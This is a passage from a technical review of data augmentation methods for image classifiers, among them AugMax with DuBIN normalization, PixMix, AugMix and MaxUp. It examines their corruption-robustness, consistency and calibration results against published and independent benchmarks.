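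The number of steps is unclear for the small datasets. In the main text, Wang and colleagues give ten steps for everything except ImageNet, but their appendix gives five for all experiments. Their code instructions use ten steps in both CIFAR training commands, but the folder name in their example of testing a trained CIFAR-10 network contains "untargeted-5-0.1", which evidently means five steps of 0.1. The choice could matter because ten steps allow m to cross its entire range, so it would make sense to run both when trying to reproduce a published score.

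Most other settings are conventional. The same folder name lists 200 epochs, a batch size of 256, an initial learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0005. The default λ is 10 for CIFAR and Tiny ImageNet, and 12 for ImageNet.

### DuBIN: separate statistics for clean and augmented images

A convolutional network turns a picture into many channels, which are maps of where particular features appear. Most such networks include batch normalization, which subtracts each channel's mean over all images in the batch and divides by its standard deviation over the same images. Two learned numbers then rescale and shift the result. The layer also keeps running averages of the means and variances, and uses these instead of the batch values at test time.

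Putting clean and hard images in one batch can distort the batch normalization statistics. Suppose a channel has a mean of 0 on clean images and 2 on AugMax images, with a variance of 1 in each group. A batch with equal numbers of both has a mean of 1 and a variance of 2. After normalization, the clean images average −0.71 and the AugMax images 0.71, so neither group is centred on zero. *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (2019) addressed this problem in ordinary adversarial training with AdvProp, which uses separate batch normalization for clean and adversarial images but the same network otherwise.

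By the same reasoning, training data with three kinds of image would need three sets of statistics. AugMax images don't fit this scheme well because they differ so much from each other. One may be mostly the original photograph and another mostly a solarized copy, so no single mean suits both. Wang and colleagues therefore add instance normalization, which computes the mean and standard deviation for each image separately.

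Their DuBIN layer (dual-batch-and-instance normalization) splits its channels in half:

- One half goes through instance normalization, whatever kind of image it comes from.
- The other half goes through one of two batch normalizations, a main one for clean images and an auxiliary one for AugMax images.

The layer then rejoins the halves. Instance normalization also removes some differences in overall contrast and brightness between images, so it could help with corruptions such as fog even without AugMax. Using it on only half the channels preserves some of the contrast and brightness information, which sometimes helps identify the object.

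A later experiment casts doubt on the usual explanation for separate batch normalizations. In *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training*, Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal (2022) trained a ResNet-50 on clean and adversarial ImageNet photographs together. By the end of training, its accuracy under attack was almost zero with one shared batch normalization, compared with more than 34% with two separate ones. But the network did as well with shared means and variances as with separate ones, as long as clean and adversarial images each had their own learned scale and shift.

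Rebuffi and colleagues found the same with layer normalization and group normalization, which compute statistics within each image and so can't suffer from mixed batches. These networks also failed under attack when the two kinds of image shared scales and shifts, but succeeded when each kind had its own. The important factor was evidently a small set of parameters that let the network treat the two kinds differently. In a vision transformer, it was enough to have two versions of a single input token, which took 768 extra parameters out of 86 million.

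These experiments used attacks on individual pixels, and AugMax images are a much milder case. The results still suggest a simpler design for AugMax, with shared statistics but separate scales and shifts. They also suggest a way to use AugMax with transformers, which usually have no batch normalization. Neither experiment tested DuBIN's instance branch, which has a different purpose.

### Which branch to use at test time

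Wang and colleagues do not say in the paper which of the two batch normalizations handles test images. The usual choice is the main branch. Rebuffi and colleagues, for example, use the parameters learned on clean images for ordinary prediction and those learned on adversarial images for protection against attacks. The choice is less obvious for a corruption test, because a foggy photograph may resemble the AugMax images more than the clean ones.

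Before relying on the released weights, a user should find the line in the test script that sets the branch and run the clean and corrupted test sets through each branch. A reported result should use the same branch for all images, because choosing the main branch for clean photographs and the auxiliary branch for corrupted ones would require knowing in advance which photographs are corrupted. The instance half of the layer doesn't need this choice, since it computes its statistics from each test image.

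The input to the main branch during training also needs checking. The published algorithm uses only the clean photograph and its AugMax version. Vaish, Wang and Strisciuglio (2024), in *Fourier-basis Functions to Bridge Augmentation Gap*, describe AugMix as AugMax's main augmentation, which implies that the main branch also receives ordinary AugMix pictures. This would affect both the training data and the statistics that the main branch stores.

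### Results on CIFAR and Tiny ImageNet

According to Wang and colleagues, AugMax with DuBIN beats the best earlier methods by 3.03 percentage points on CIFAR-10-C, 3.49 on CIFAR-100-C and 1.82 on Tiny ImageNet-C, but by only 0.71 on ImageNet-C. The method changes the network's normalization layers as well as its training images, so these gains can't be attributed to the adversarial weights alone.

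An ablation on CIFAR-100-C separates the two. The table gives robust accuracy:

| Augmentation | Normalization | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AugMix | ordinary batch normalization | 64.56% |
| AugMix | DuBIN | 65.02% |
| AugMax | two batch normalizations, no instance branch | 65.06% |
| AugMax | DuBIN | 66.35% |

The full package lowers error from AugMix's 35.44% to 33.65%, which removes about one mistake in twenty. This 1.79-point gain is about half the headline figure for the same test set, so the headline figure is closer to a best case than to what a user should expect.

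DuBIN alone gives AugMix 0.46 points. AugMax without the instance branch gains 0.50 points, including any benefit from having two batch normalizations. Improvements this small could be due to chance. Together, the two parts gain 0.83 points more than the sum of their separate gains. Switching from AugMix to AugMax adds 1.33 points when the network already uses DuBIN, and adding the instance branch to AugMax adds 1.29. This fits the argument that AugMax images vary too much for ordinary normalization. A developer who adopts the adversarial weights but keeps a standard network should therefore expect little improvement.

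The ResNet-18 results on CIFAR-100-C are less certain. Wang and colleagues report an accuracy of 65.75% for AugMax with DuBIN in one table and 64.02% in another. This 1.73-point gap is almost as large as the entire gain in the ablation. According to their instructions, they also used a loss weight of λ = 1 for this network instead of the default of 10. One table may use the default weight and the other the reduced weight, which would explain the gap and show that AugMax is sensitive to this setting. On a new network, it is worth trying both values and tuning AugMix to the same extent before comparing the two methods.

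The two figures correspond to errors of 34.3% and 36.0%. The 35.0% error that Huang and colleagues got for AugMix on a ResNet-18 falls between them, and both are well above the 31.4% for PixMix, although training settings differ between the groups.

### What happens when more of the augmentation is adversarial

Wang and colleagues found that choosing worst-case operations greatly reduced performance on CIFAR-100-C in the two variants they tested, although such operations might be expected to help more than worst-case weights.

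AdvMix keeps AugMix's random operations and random mixing weights but makes the strengths of the operations adversarial. It draws five sets of strengths, such as rotation angles and shifting distances, and trains on the set with the highest loss. Its accuracy was 56.89%, almost eight points below AugMix. AdvMax chooses strengths as AdvMix does, searches for mixing weights as AugMax does, and also applies an attack that warps the picture by moving its pixels slightly. Its accuracy was 38.65%. Because AdvMax adds both the weight search and the warping attack, the further loss of 18 points cannot be attributed to either one. The warping attack seems the likelier cause, since worst-case weights did no harm in AugMax.

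Choosing the worst of five random draws changes the training data considerably. Suppose a picture becomes harder the further it is rotated, and angles are drawn evenly between zero and a maximum. A single draw falls in the lower half of the range 50% of the time, but the largest of five does so only one time in 32, and its average is five-sixths of the maximum. The network then trains almost entirely on strong rotations.

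*A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) offers a reason why this would hurt. It argues that an augmentation method should first of all produce many pictures close to the original, because a network that handles this neighbourhood well will probably also cope with changes it was not trained on. AdvMix thins out AugMix's dense coverage of this neighbourhood, which fits its poor result.

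The same account fits AugMax less easily. Five upward steps in m leave no blend with more than half of the original in it, so AugMax also produces fewer pictures close to the original. However, its loss includes the clean photograph, and if AugMix pictures pass through the main branch, as Vaish and colleagues imply, they would supply the missing nearby pictures. More generally, the paper on flat minima recommends combining adversarial training with a method like AugMix, so that the network trains on pictures both near to and far from the originals.

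### Related methods

MaxUp, a simpler method, finds hard images without gradient ascent. Gong, Ren and colleagues, in *MaxUp*, make several randomly augmented copies of each photograph, compute the loss on all of them and train only on the copy with the highest loss. They show that this amounts to a penalty on sensitivity. For random noise with standard deviation σ, the expected highest loss is approximately

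average loss + c × (size of the loss's gradient with respect to the picture)

where c grows with the number of copies. It is about 1.03σ with four copies and 1.54σ with ten. Training on the average copy has no such term, because small increases and decreases in the loss cancel out. A similar approximation applies to AugMax. A few small sign-gradient steps raise the loss in proportion to the sum of the absolute gradients for m and the p values, so training on the result penalises a network for being sensitive to the blending proportions.

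Gong and colleagues mainly wanted to improve clean accuracy. On ImageNet, choosing the worst of four CutMix images raised a ResNet-50 from 78.6% to 78.9% and a ResNet-101 from 79.83% to 80.26%. They trained already-trained networks with MaxUp for 20 more epochs, so the extra training may account for part of these small gains.

MaxUp succeeds where AdvMix fails, although both choose the hardest of a few random draws. This may be because their draws vary in different ways. CutMix versions of a photograph differ in which patch covers which part of it, so the hardest need not be the most heavily altered. AdvMix's draws differ only in strength, so the hardest is usually the most heavily altered. Gong and colleagues also prefer a mild search because stronger attacks tend to improve robustness but lower clean accuracy.

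AdversarialAugment distorts images by perturbing a network's parameters, as DeepAugment does, but it searches for perturbations that mislead the classifier instead of drawing them at random. Its search covers the parameters of a whole network, whereas AugMax adjusts only a few mixing proportions.

Adversarial AutoMixup, or AdAutoMix, trains a second network to mix pairs of different photographs in ways that the classifier finds hard. Its adversarial part does more for clean accuracy than for corruptions. *S²-FracMix* gives these CIFAR-100 accuracies for a ResNet-18, next to those for AutoMix, which learns to mix without trying to mislead the classifier:

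| Method | Clean images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| AutoMix | 80.02% | 50.75% |
| AdAutoMix | 81.55% | 51.44% |

Even the lower of AugMax's two ResNet-18 results on corrupted images, 64.02%, is more than 12 points higher. The training recipes differ, but a gap that large suggests that altering a photograph in varied ways protects against corruptions better than mixing it with another photograph, even when the mixing method is sophisticated.

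*Improving Mixup Calibration with Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) found a similar pattern for three existing mixing methods after adding training on worst-case changes. Calibration improved in all six comparisons on corrupted images, while accuracy changed by at most 1.5 points and fell in two.

*Learning Adversarial Augmentation Policies for Robust Garlic Seedling Detection* (2026) trains a policy network to choose the operations, which AugMax picks at random. For each photograph, the network assigns probabilities to pairs of operations and strengths. The program samples several sets of operations, applies them, and blends the altered picture with the original through a mask, so that the change can vary across the picture. It then rewards the policy network for choices that raise the detector's loss. Because the choice of operation is discrete and has no gradient,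 this method needs repeated trials, whereas AugMax can use gradient ascent. The policy can also leave the image unchanged, which may keep it from collapsing into constant heavy distortion the way AdvMix did.

Vaish and colleagues challenge AugMax most directly, by keeping DuBIN but dropping the search. Their method, Auxiliary Fourier-basis Augmentation (AFA), adds a striped wave pattern to each colour channel of a photograph. It draws the direction and spacing of the stripes uniformly from their full ranges, and the strength from an exponential distribution, so strong patterns are rare. The striped images go through the auxiliary batch normalization and AugMix images through the main one. The loss is the average of the classification losses on the two sets of images. Vaish and colleagues also tested a version with the consistency loss.

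They report accuracy equal to or better than AugMax's, with the clearest advantage on ImageNet. Evidently, random patterns can serve as hard examples if they are unlike anything else in the training data, and a network with a separate branch can learn from them without a worst-case search.

AFA replaces AugMax's images with a new kind of distortion as well as dropping the adversarial search, so its results don't show that the search is useless. The closest test of the search itself is the CIFAR-100-C ablation, in which AugMix and AugMax both used DuBIN and the adversarial weights improved the result by 1.33 points. For a developer willing to change the augmentation, AFA looks like the better option, since it reaches at least the same accuracy with one random draw per colour channel instead of five or ten rounds of gradient ascent.

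## Do the corruption and consistency gains hold up?

Hendrycks and colleagues present PixMix as the first augmentation method that beats ordinary training (cropping and mirroring only) on all their safety measures. The table gives their results for corruptions, consistency, renditions and adversarial attacks as percentages, where lower is better.

| Test | Ordinary training | AugMix | PixMix |
|---|---|---|---|
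| CIFAR-10-C, average error | 26.4 | 12.4 | 9.5 |
| CIFAR-100-C, average error | 50.0 | 35.4 | 30.5 |
| ImageNet-C, mCE | 78.2 | 71.0 | 65.8 |
| ImageNet-C-bar, average error | 61.0 | 56.5 | 44.3 |
| CIFAR-10-P, flip rate | 3.4 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| CIFAR-100-P, flip rate | 10.7 | 6.5 | 5.7 |
| ImageNet-P, mFR | 58.0 | 52.7 | 51.1 |
| ImageNet-R, error | 63.8 | 61.7 | 60.1 |
| CIFAR-100 under attack, error | 96.8 | 95.6 | 92.9 |

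PixMix clearly makes models more robust to corruptions than ordinary training does. Its lead over AugMix is less certain, partly because the AugMix column leaves out the consistency loss. *Optimizing Data Augmentation through Bayesian Model Selection* (2025) lists a published mCE of 65.3 for AugMix, slightly better than PixMix's 65.8.

### Which corruptions supply the lead on ImageNet-C

The average hides large differences between types of corruption. These are average corruption errors for each group, calculated from the 15 separate scores in the PixMix paper:

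| Group | Ordinary training | AugMix | PixMix | PixMix's lead over AugMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise (3 corruptions) | 79.3 | 69.7 | 52.0 | 17.7 |
| Blur (4) | 82.5 | 76.3 | 78.8 | −2.5 |
| Weather (4) | 72.3 | 65.8 | 60.0 | 5.8 |
| Digital (4) | 79.3 | 72.3 | 69.3 | 3.0 |
| All 15 | 78.2 | 71.0 | 65.8 | 5.2 |

Without the three noise corruptions, the lead falls from 5.2 to about 2 points. PixMix is slightly worse than AugMix on blur, scoring 77 against 71 on zoom blur and 77 against 74 on motion blur (lower is better). AugMix, even without its consistency loss, is therefore the better choice for cameras that mostly produce blurred pictures.

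PixMix also clearly improves on AugMix outside the noise corruptions. It scores 62 against AugMix's 73 on snow, 64 against 74 on frost, and 53 against 59 on contrast, where lower is better. The contrast result is weaker evidence because PixMix's own operations include contrast changes. On the remaining nine corruptions, the two methods are nearly level, with AugMix ahead by 0.2 points on average.

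PixMix's gains on snow and frost may come from its fractals, which add texture over the photograph much as those two corruptions do. Fog doesn't fit this explanation. PixMix and AugMix both score 58 on it, even though Hendrycks and Dietterich generate their fog with an algorithm that produces a cloud-like fractal.

The gains over ordinary training extend beyond noise corruptions. On the other twelve corruptions, PixMix lowers the average corruption error by 8.7 points and AugMix by 6.6.

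The published breakdown contains at least one mistake. It lists the same 15 scores for CutMix as for ordinary training, although their overall mCEs differ. The PixMix and AugMix rows do average to their published totals.

### Augmentations help most on corruptions that resemble them

In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) found that an augmentation can resemble a test corruption even when the two have different names and use different algorithms, and that much of the benefit comes from such resemblances. PixMix's large gain on noise may therefore not be evidence of robustness to unfamiliar corruptions, even though PixMix adds no noise to its training images.

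In the simplest example, networks were each trained on CIFAR-10 with one kind of alteration and tested on motion blur. Geometric alterations helped considerably and colour alterations did not, because averaging several shifted copies of a picture produces something that looks like motion blur.

To measure resemblance in general, they used the last hidden layer of a trained classifier, where each image corresponds to a list of numbers:

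1. Apply one alteration to a sample of photographs and record the average change in these numbers.
2. Do the same for a corruption, averaging over many random versions of it.
3. Draw 100,000 random alterations from the augmentation method and find the one closest to the corruption. Its distance is the method's score, called the minimal sample distance.

They use the closest alteration because a network needs only a few similar examples. When they trained on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise, error on impulse noise stayed low until the noise made up almost none of the mixture. But the average distance grew steadily as the share of noise fell.

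Mintun and colleagues then trained networks with all 512 subsets of nine standard operations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6. It was 0.27 for brightness and 0.90 for impulse noise. Solarizing, for example, creates bright pixels as impulse noise does, and including it brought the training images closer to that corruption.

AugMix uses both solarizing and shifting, so it benefits from these resemblances too. In another experiment, Mintun and colleagues sampled 100,000 AugMix alterations and trained only on selected ones. Training on the alterations closest to the test corruptions improved accuracy by about one point over normal AugMix, while training on the most distant ones lowered it by about five.

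Test corruptions can therefore resemble the training alterations even when the named corruptions are left out of training, as in the AugMix paper. This resemblance is legitimate, because a method that produces many kinds of alteration is more likely to come close to whatever corruption appears in use. Mintun and colleagues also found that adding dissimilar alterations does little harm. However, a score on one benchmark may not predict the score on another.

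### ImageNet-C-bar and PixMix's 12-point lead

Mintun and colleagues built ImageNet-C-bar to test this. They wrote 30 new corruptions, generated 100,000 candidate sets of ten, and required each set to be about as hard as ImageNet-C for a conventionally trained network. They then chose the ten corruptions that contributed most to the distance from ImageNet-C.

Every augmentation method tested had a higher error on the new set than on ImageNet-C. AugMix's error rose from 49.2% to 52.4%, while ordinary training stayed at about 58%. Patch Gaussian, which adds noise in square patches, rose from 49.3% to 56.6% and lost nearly all its advantage over ordinary training.

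PixMix seems to do much better here, with an error of 44.3% against 56.5% for AugMix. Hendrycks and colleagues report these errors by corruption:

| Corruption | Ordinary training | Mixup | AugMix | PixMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentric sine waves | 86 | 80 | 83 | 48 |
| Single-frequency pattern | 80 | 72 | 76 | 47 |
| Plasma noise | 77 | 68 | 71 | 48 |
| Blue noise | 62 | 58 | 51 | 40 |
| Inverse sparkles | 78 | 71 | 75 | 65 |
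| Brown noise | 45 | 38 | 42 | 34 |
| Sparkles | 38 | 35 | 36 | 33 |
| Perlin noise | 41 | 36 | 38 | 37 |
| Refraction | 48 | 44 | 45 | 44 |
| Checkerboard | 55 | 49 | 48 | 48 |

The first three corruptions supply about 72% of PixMix's lead over AugMix. On the other seven, the lead averages 4.9 points.

Plasma noise, concentric waves and single-frequency patterns all look like pictures that PixMix might mix in. Plasma noise is a cloudy pattern with detail at several scales, which makes it a kind of fractal. The other two consist of rings and stripes, much like the fine, repeating textures in visualizations of early network layers. Mintun and colleagues selected their corruptions to be far from ImageNet-C, which did not rule out corruptions that resemble fractals or visualizations.

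Another possibility is that laying any second picture over a photograph teaches a network to ignore overlays. Mixup, which overlays ordinary photographs, provides a rough check. It helps on all three patterns, but those patterns account for only about 39% of its total improvement over ordinary training, compared with 60% for PixMix. The pictures that PixMix mixes in therefore seem to matter, as well as the overlaying itself.

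Resemblance doesn't explain everything, though. Perlin noise is also cloudy, but PixMix improves on AugMix by only one point on it. On inverse sparkles, which look nothing like a typical fractal, the improvement is ten points. None of the augmentation methods that Mintun and colleagues tested lowered error on inverse sparkles by more than about two points compared with ordinary training, while the PixMix paper reports a 13-point reduction.

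The small-image version of the benchmark gives a cleaner comparison because its ten corruptions, which include circular motion blur, ripples and colour fringes, use none of the three patterns. PixMix still beats AugMix there, by 4.5 points on CIFAR-100 (36.7% against 41.2%) and 2.8 points on CIFAR-10 (13.6% against 16.4%). These leads are close to those on the standard CIFAR corruptions. About five points is therefore a more realistic estimate of PixMix's advantage over this version of AugMix on unfamiliar corruptions than the headline 12.

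Computing the minimal sample distance between PixMix images and each new corruption would help settle the question. So would running PixMix on ImageNet-C-bar with only altered copies, since Hendrycks and colleagues tested that variant only on CIFAR-100's standard corruptions.

### The noise-based methods in the appendix

PixMix has the best mCE and flip rate in the main ImageNet table of its paper, but not in the paper as a whole. Hendrycks and colleagues list several noise-based methods in an appendix, arguing that these methods' training images sometimes nearly overlap with the test corruptions and may give them an unfair advantage. EDSR here means training on images from the EDSR half of DeepAugment. ANT adds noise that a generator has learned to make as misleading as possible, and the speckle method adds one simple type of noise.

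The flip-rate columns list ImageNet-P's two noise perturbations separately from its other eight. Each group's average is calculated from the paper's scores for the individual perturbations.

| Method | Clean error | mCE | mFR, two noises | mFR, eight other changes | mFR, all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 23.9 | 78.2 | 58.5 | 57.9 | 58.0 |
| Speckle | 24.2 | 72.7 | 33.0 | 55.8 | 51.2 |
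| Noise2Net | 22.7 | 71.6 | 53.5 | 50.8 | 51.5 |
| ANT | 23.9 | 67.0 | 38.5 | 50.4 | 48.0 |
| EDSR | 23.5 | 65.4 | 36.0 | 46.9 | 44.6 |
| PixMix | 22.6 | 65.8 | not reported | not reported | 51.1 |

EDSR beats PixMix on both measures, narrowly on mCE and by 6.5 points on flip rate. ANT also has a better flip rate than PixMix, at 48.0. The objection about overlap is partly valid, but it also applies to PixMix, since most of PixMix's lead over AugMix comes from noise.

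Hendrycks and colleagues respond that ANT and the speckle method owe their low flip rates mostly to the noise categories, and that PixMix has the most stable predictions once those categories are excluded. The first claim is right for the speckle method, where noise accounts for about three quarters of the improvement over ordinary training, but not for ANT, where it accounts for only about 40%.

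The second part is hard to reconcile with their own figures. The breakdown has no row for PixMix, but PixMix's overall score limits what the missing values can be. PixMix could beat EDSR's 46.9 on the eight other changes only if its average flip rate on the two noises were above 68, almost ten points worse than ordinary training. That is very unlikely for a method whose largest accuracy gains are on noise. Until someone publishes the missing row, EDSR is the better-supported choice for stable predictions.

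Adversarial training gives even lower flip rates, down to 29.2, but that network mislabels 37.2% of clean images.

PixMix leads AugMix in consistency by only 1.6 points on ImageNet-P, and the two methods tie on CIFAR-10. When PixMix mixes in only fractals, its ImageNet flip rate is 52.6, almost the same as AugMix's 52.7, so the lead depends on the feature visualizations. The comparison also favours PixMix more on consistency than on other measures, because AugMix was run without its consistency loss, which trains directly for stable predictions. Wang and colleagues report no flip rates for AugMax.

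PixMix keeps a large lead over EDSR on ImageNet-C-bar, where EDSR's error is 54.7%. The ANT and speckle errors in the same column, 61.0% and 62.1%, are less reliable. They are identical to the two methods' errors on ImageNet-R, which suggests a copying mistake. Mintun and colleagues measured 53.9% for ANT on ImageNet-C-bar.

### Independent tests

Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) provide the most useful outside check of the ImageNet results in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*. They tested 48 versions of ResNet-50 on one computer system with identical image processing, because published scores often come from inconsistent test procedures. For example, some researchers resize and crop ImageNet-C images that are already the right size, which removes detail.

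These are accuracies in percent, so higher is better. The ImageNet-C column averages 19 corruptions, including the four extra ones.

| Model | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar | ImageNet-R | Weak attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 41.1 | 39.7 | 36.2 | 18.4 |
| AugMix, 180 epochs | 50.8 | 46.2 | 41.0 | 31.0 |
| PixMix, 90 epochs | 51.9 | 57.8 | 39.9 | 22.3 |
| PixMix, 180 epochs | 53.0 | 59.5 | 40.3 | 23.0 |

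PixMix's improvement over ordinary training holds up well, at 11 to 12 points on ImageNet-C, but its lead over AugMix shrinks to between one and two points. AugMix does better here than in the PixMix paper, probably because AugMix's creators trained the weights used here with the consistency loss.

On ImageNet-C-bar, PixMix still leads by more than 13 points with the longer training run. It is also more accurate on this set than on ImageNet-C, while AugMix and ordinary training are less accurate. All the methods that Mintun and colleagues tested also did worse on ImageNet-C-bar, so PixMix's higher accuracy there is further evidence that the set happens to suit it.

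PixMix beats AugMix by a wide margin on ImageNet-C-bar but loses to it on ImageNet-R and under adversarial attack. Testing only on ImageNet-C-bar would therefore overstate PixMix's advantage. Gavrikov and Keuper recommend that benchmark to researchers with little computing time, because accuracy on it correlates well with accuracy on most other benchmarks.

PixMix also showed gains in independent training runs on CIFAR-100-C. Huang and colleagues found a lead over AugMix less than half as large as the one in the PixMix paper. Matsuo and colleagues confirmed the large gain over ordinary training but did not retrain AugMix.

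The 2026 comparisons add little, and *S²-FracMix* only reuses PixMix's published scores. In their InstructMixup paper, Islam and colleagues report slightly lower error for AugMix than for PixMix under mild Gaussian noise (25.74% against 25.98%) and random pixel replacement (38.68% against 38.95%). This seems to contradict PixMix's large lead on noise, but the noise is much weaker than in ImageNet-C. The figures are also suspiciously regular, with AugMix ahead in all 17 of the tables' comparisons with PixMix, always by less than half a point.

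RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, also gives no sign that PixMix has replaced AugMix. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) reports that the top method there for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 corruptions is NoisyMix, which combines AugMix and its consistency loss with a noisy form of Mixup inside the network. This is weak evidence against PixMix, because the ranking covers only submitted models.

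### Paintings, toys and adversarial attacks

On ImageNet-R, which consists of paintings, toys and other renditions, PixMix has an error of 60.1%, compared with 61.7% for AugMix and 63.8% for ordinary training. Stylised training does better, at 58.5%, but it repaints training photographs in the styles of other pictures, so it is another method whose training images resemble the test images. It also raises error on clean images to 25.4%, while PixMix lowers it to 22.6%.

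In their discussion, Hendrycks and colleagues name stylised training as the only method that beats PixMix on this test, but their appendix shows that Noise2Net does too. Noise2Net's error of 57.6% is lower than that of stylised training, and its clean error of 22.7% is practically the same as PixMix's, so it looks like the best of the three for renditions. The outside test also reverses the order of AugMix and PixMix, with AugMix ahead by 0.7 points even when PixMix trains for 180 epochs.

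The adversarial results are weaker still. The attack changes each pixel value by at most 2 on a 0 to 255 scale, taking 20 small steps to increase the loss. PixMix lowers the error from 96.8% to 92.9% on CIFAR-100 and from 91.3% to 82.1% on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, the same attack reduces accuracy to zero for every method compared.

The gain on CIFAR-100 also depends on which pictures are mixed in. The error is 91.5% with visualizations alone and 95.5% with fractal art alone. Without any mixing set it is 96.7%, no better than ordinary training, and with FractalDB it rises to 98.2%. Matsuo and colleagues repeated the fractal art experiment and got 93.2%. These two runs of the same method differ by 2.3 points, more than half the total gain of 3.9 points.

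Gavrikov and Keuper used a much weaker attack, which changes each pixel value by at most half a step. Under this attack, PixMix reached 23.0% accuracy with the longer training run, AugMix reached 31.0%, and the best adversarially trained networks reached over 64%. Those networks were less accurate on clean images, at 70% to 73% compared with 76% for ordinary training. Adversarial training is still the better choice where deliberate attacks are expected, because neither PixMix nor AugMix is an adequate defence.

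## Do the calibration and anomaly-detection gains hold up?

PixMix more than halves AugMix's calibration error on corrupted CIFAR-100 images, from 18.8 to 8.1. The table gives the RMS calibration errors, in percentage points, that Hendrycks and colleagues measured. Lower is better.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Mixup | AugMix | PixMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 22.7 | 12.1 | 9.4 | 3.7 |
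| CIFAR-100, clean | 14.6 | 10.5 | 12.5 | 7.0 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 31.2 | 13.0 | 18.8 | 8.1 |
| ImageNet, clean | 5.6 | 5.8 | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| ImageNet-C | 12.0 | 7.3 | 9.2 | 6.3 |
| ImageNet-C-bar | 20.7 | 13.2 | 15.0 | 5.8 |
| ImageNet-R | 19.7 | 44.6 | 13.2 | 11.0 |

PixMix has the lowest error in every row, but some methods outside the table come close on ImageNet. AutoAugment also scores 3.6 on clean images, and stylised training scores 6.5 on ImageNet-C. As with the corruption results, the AugMix network was trained without its consistency loss.

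### How much of the calibration gain comes from accuracy

An overconfident network can become better calibrated by lowering its confidence or by being right more often. If its confidence stays the same and its accuracy rises by ten points, the gap between them shrinks by ten points. Comparing the changes in accuracy and calibration error on CIFAR-100-C therefore gives a rough idea of how each method improves calibration. Both columns show the change from ordinary training in percentage points.

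| Method | Rise in accuracy | Fall in calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Mixup | 2.0 | 18.2 |
| AugMix | 14.6 | 12.4 |
| PixMix | 19.5 | 23.1 |

Mixup hardly improves accuracy, so nearly all its calibration gain must come from lower confidence. PixMix's gain could come mostly from higher accuracy and partly from lower confidence. AugMix's calibration error falls by less than its accuracy rises, which suggests that it is slightly more confident on corrupted images than an ordinary network. Higher accuracy can explain about 4.9 points of PixMix's 10.7-point calibration lead over AugMix, so lower confidence probably accounts for the rest.

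On ImageNet-C-bar, PixMix leads AugMix by 9.2 points in calibration and 12.2 points in accuracy. The higher accuracy could explain the whole calibration lead, and much of it comes from corruptions that look like the pictures PixMix mixes into its training images. The results on ImageNet-C and CIFAR-100-C are a better guide to calibration on unfamiliar images.

### Why hard images with unchanged labels might reduce overconfidence

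When training photographs are easy enough for a network to label them all correctly, it can still lower its loss by becoming more confident, because the loss reaches zero only at 100% confidence.

Training on hard images can make a network less confident. Suppose there are two classes and fractals hide the object so well in some training images that the network labels only 80% of them correctly. If it assigns 80% probability to its chosen label on these images, its average loss is 0.50. At 99% probability, the average loss rises to 0.93 because each mistake adds a much larger loss. Training therefore pushes the network's confidence on such images towards 80%, and its confidence may also be lower on foggy or noisy photographs.

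This explanation is a conjecture for PixMix, because Hendrycks and colleagues do not report how often their networks mislabel the mixed training images. That rate would be the first thing to check. The explanation fits their finding that mixing-set pictures improve calibration more than altered copies do, but only if the pictures hide more of the object than the copies do.

*On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps* (2023) offers some theoretical support. It shows that a modified Mixup can constrain a network's confidence far from the training images, and suggests that the idea extends to other augmentation methods. But Mixup also blends the labels, which directly teaches the network to be less confident, so the result does not necessarily apply to methods that leave the labels unchanged.

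Blended labels can also lower confidence too far. On clean CIFAR-10 images, Mixup's calibration error is 12.5, about twice the 6.4 of ordinary training. *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration* (2020) explains that this does little harm on corrupted images because networks become more overconfident as corruption gets worse, so lowering their confidence helps offset the error. PixMix improves calibration on both clean and corrupted images, which makes it safer than Mixup for a system that will process both.

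### Would temperature scaling close the gap?

Temperature scaling corrects a trained network's confidence with a single number, T. A classifier computes a raw score for each class and then converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every score by T before this conversion. The developer chooses T using labelled photographs that the network did not train on.

For example, with two classes and scores of 4 and 1, the network assigns 95% to the first class. Dividing the scores by T = 2 gives 2 and 0.5, and the probability falls to 82%. The ranking of the classes for each picture never changes, so accuracy stays the same.

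This correction is so easy to apply that PixMix's calibration lead matters only if it remains afterward, which Hendrycks and colleagues did not test. On clean images, much of the lead would probably disappear. *Beyond One-Hot Labels* (2025) reports AugMix's expected calibration error (ECE), a weighted average of the gaps between confidence and accuracy without squaring, before and after temperature scaling. For a ResNet-50 on what is evidently CIFAR-100, scaling lowers the error from 10.93 to 2.49, a reduction of about three quarters. PixMix's clean calibration error is only 44% below AugMix's.

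Confidence on corrupted images is harder to correct this way. A developer normally chooses T on clean photographs, where the network is only mildly overconfident, so the same T is too low for images with thick fog. For one Wide ResNet, *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration* (2022) gives an average temperature of 1.22, which in a two-class case lowers a confidence of 90% only to 86%. In the same paper, choosing a separate temperature for each image gave consistently better calibration on CIFAR-10-C than using a single one.

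Theoretical work also supports this. *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps* shows that temperature scaling works less well the more the classes overlap, while the modified Mixup still works well. Corruptions plausibly increase overlap, since a badly blurred cat can look like a badly blurred dog, but the paper's simplest demonstration uses two artificial clouds of points, not corrupted photographs.

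PixMix may therefore keep part of its lead on corrupted images, but how much is unknown. Researchers could measure this by choosing T for an AugMix network and a PixMix network on the same clean photographs, then comparing their calibration on ImageNet-C. Until someone does, developers should apply temperature scaling whichever augmentation they use.

### An outside check of calibration on clean images

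Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, measured 56 ResNet-50 networks that had all trained on ImageNet. Most came from the collection that Gavrikov and Keuper used for their corruption tests. These are expected calibration errors on clean images:

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.19% | 3.62 |
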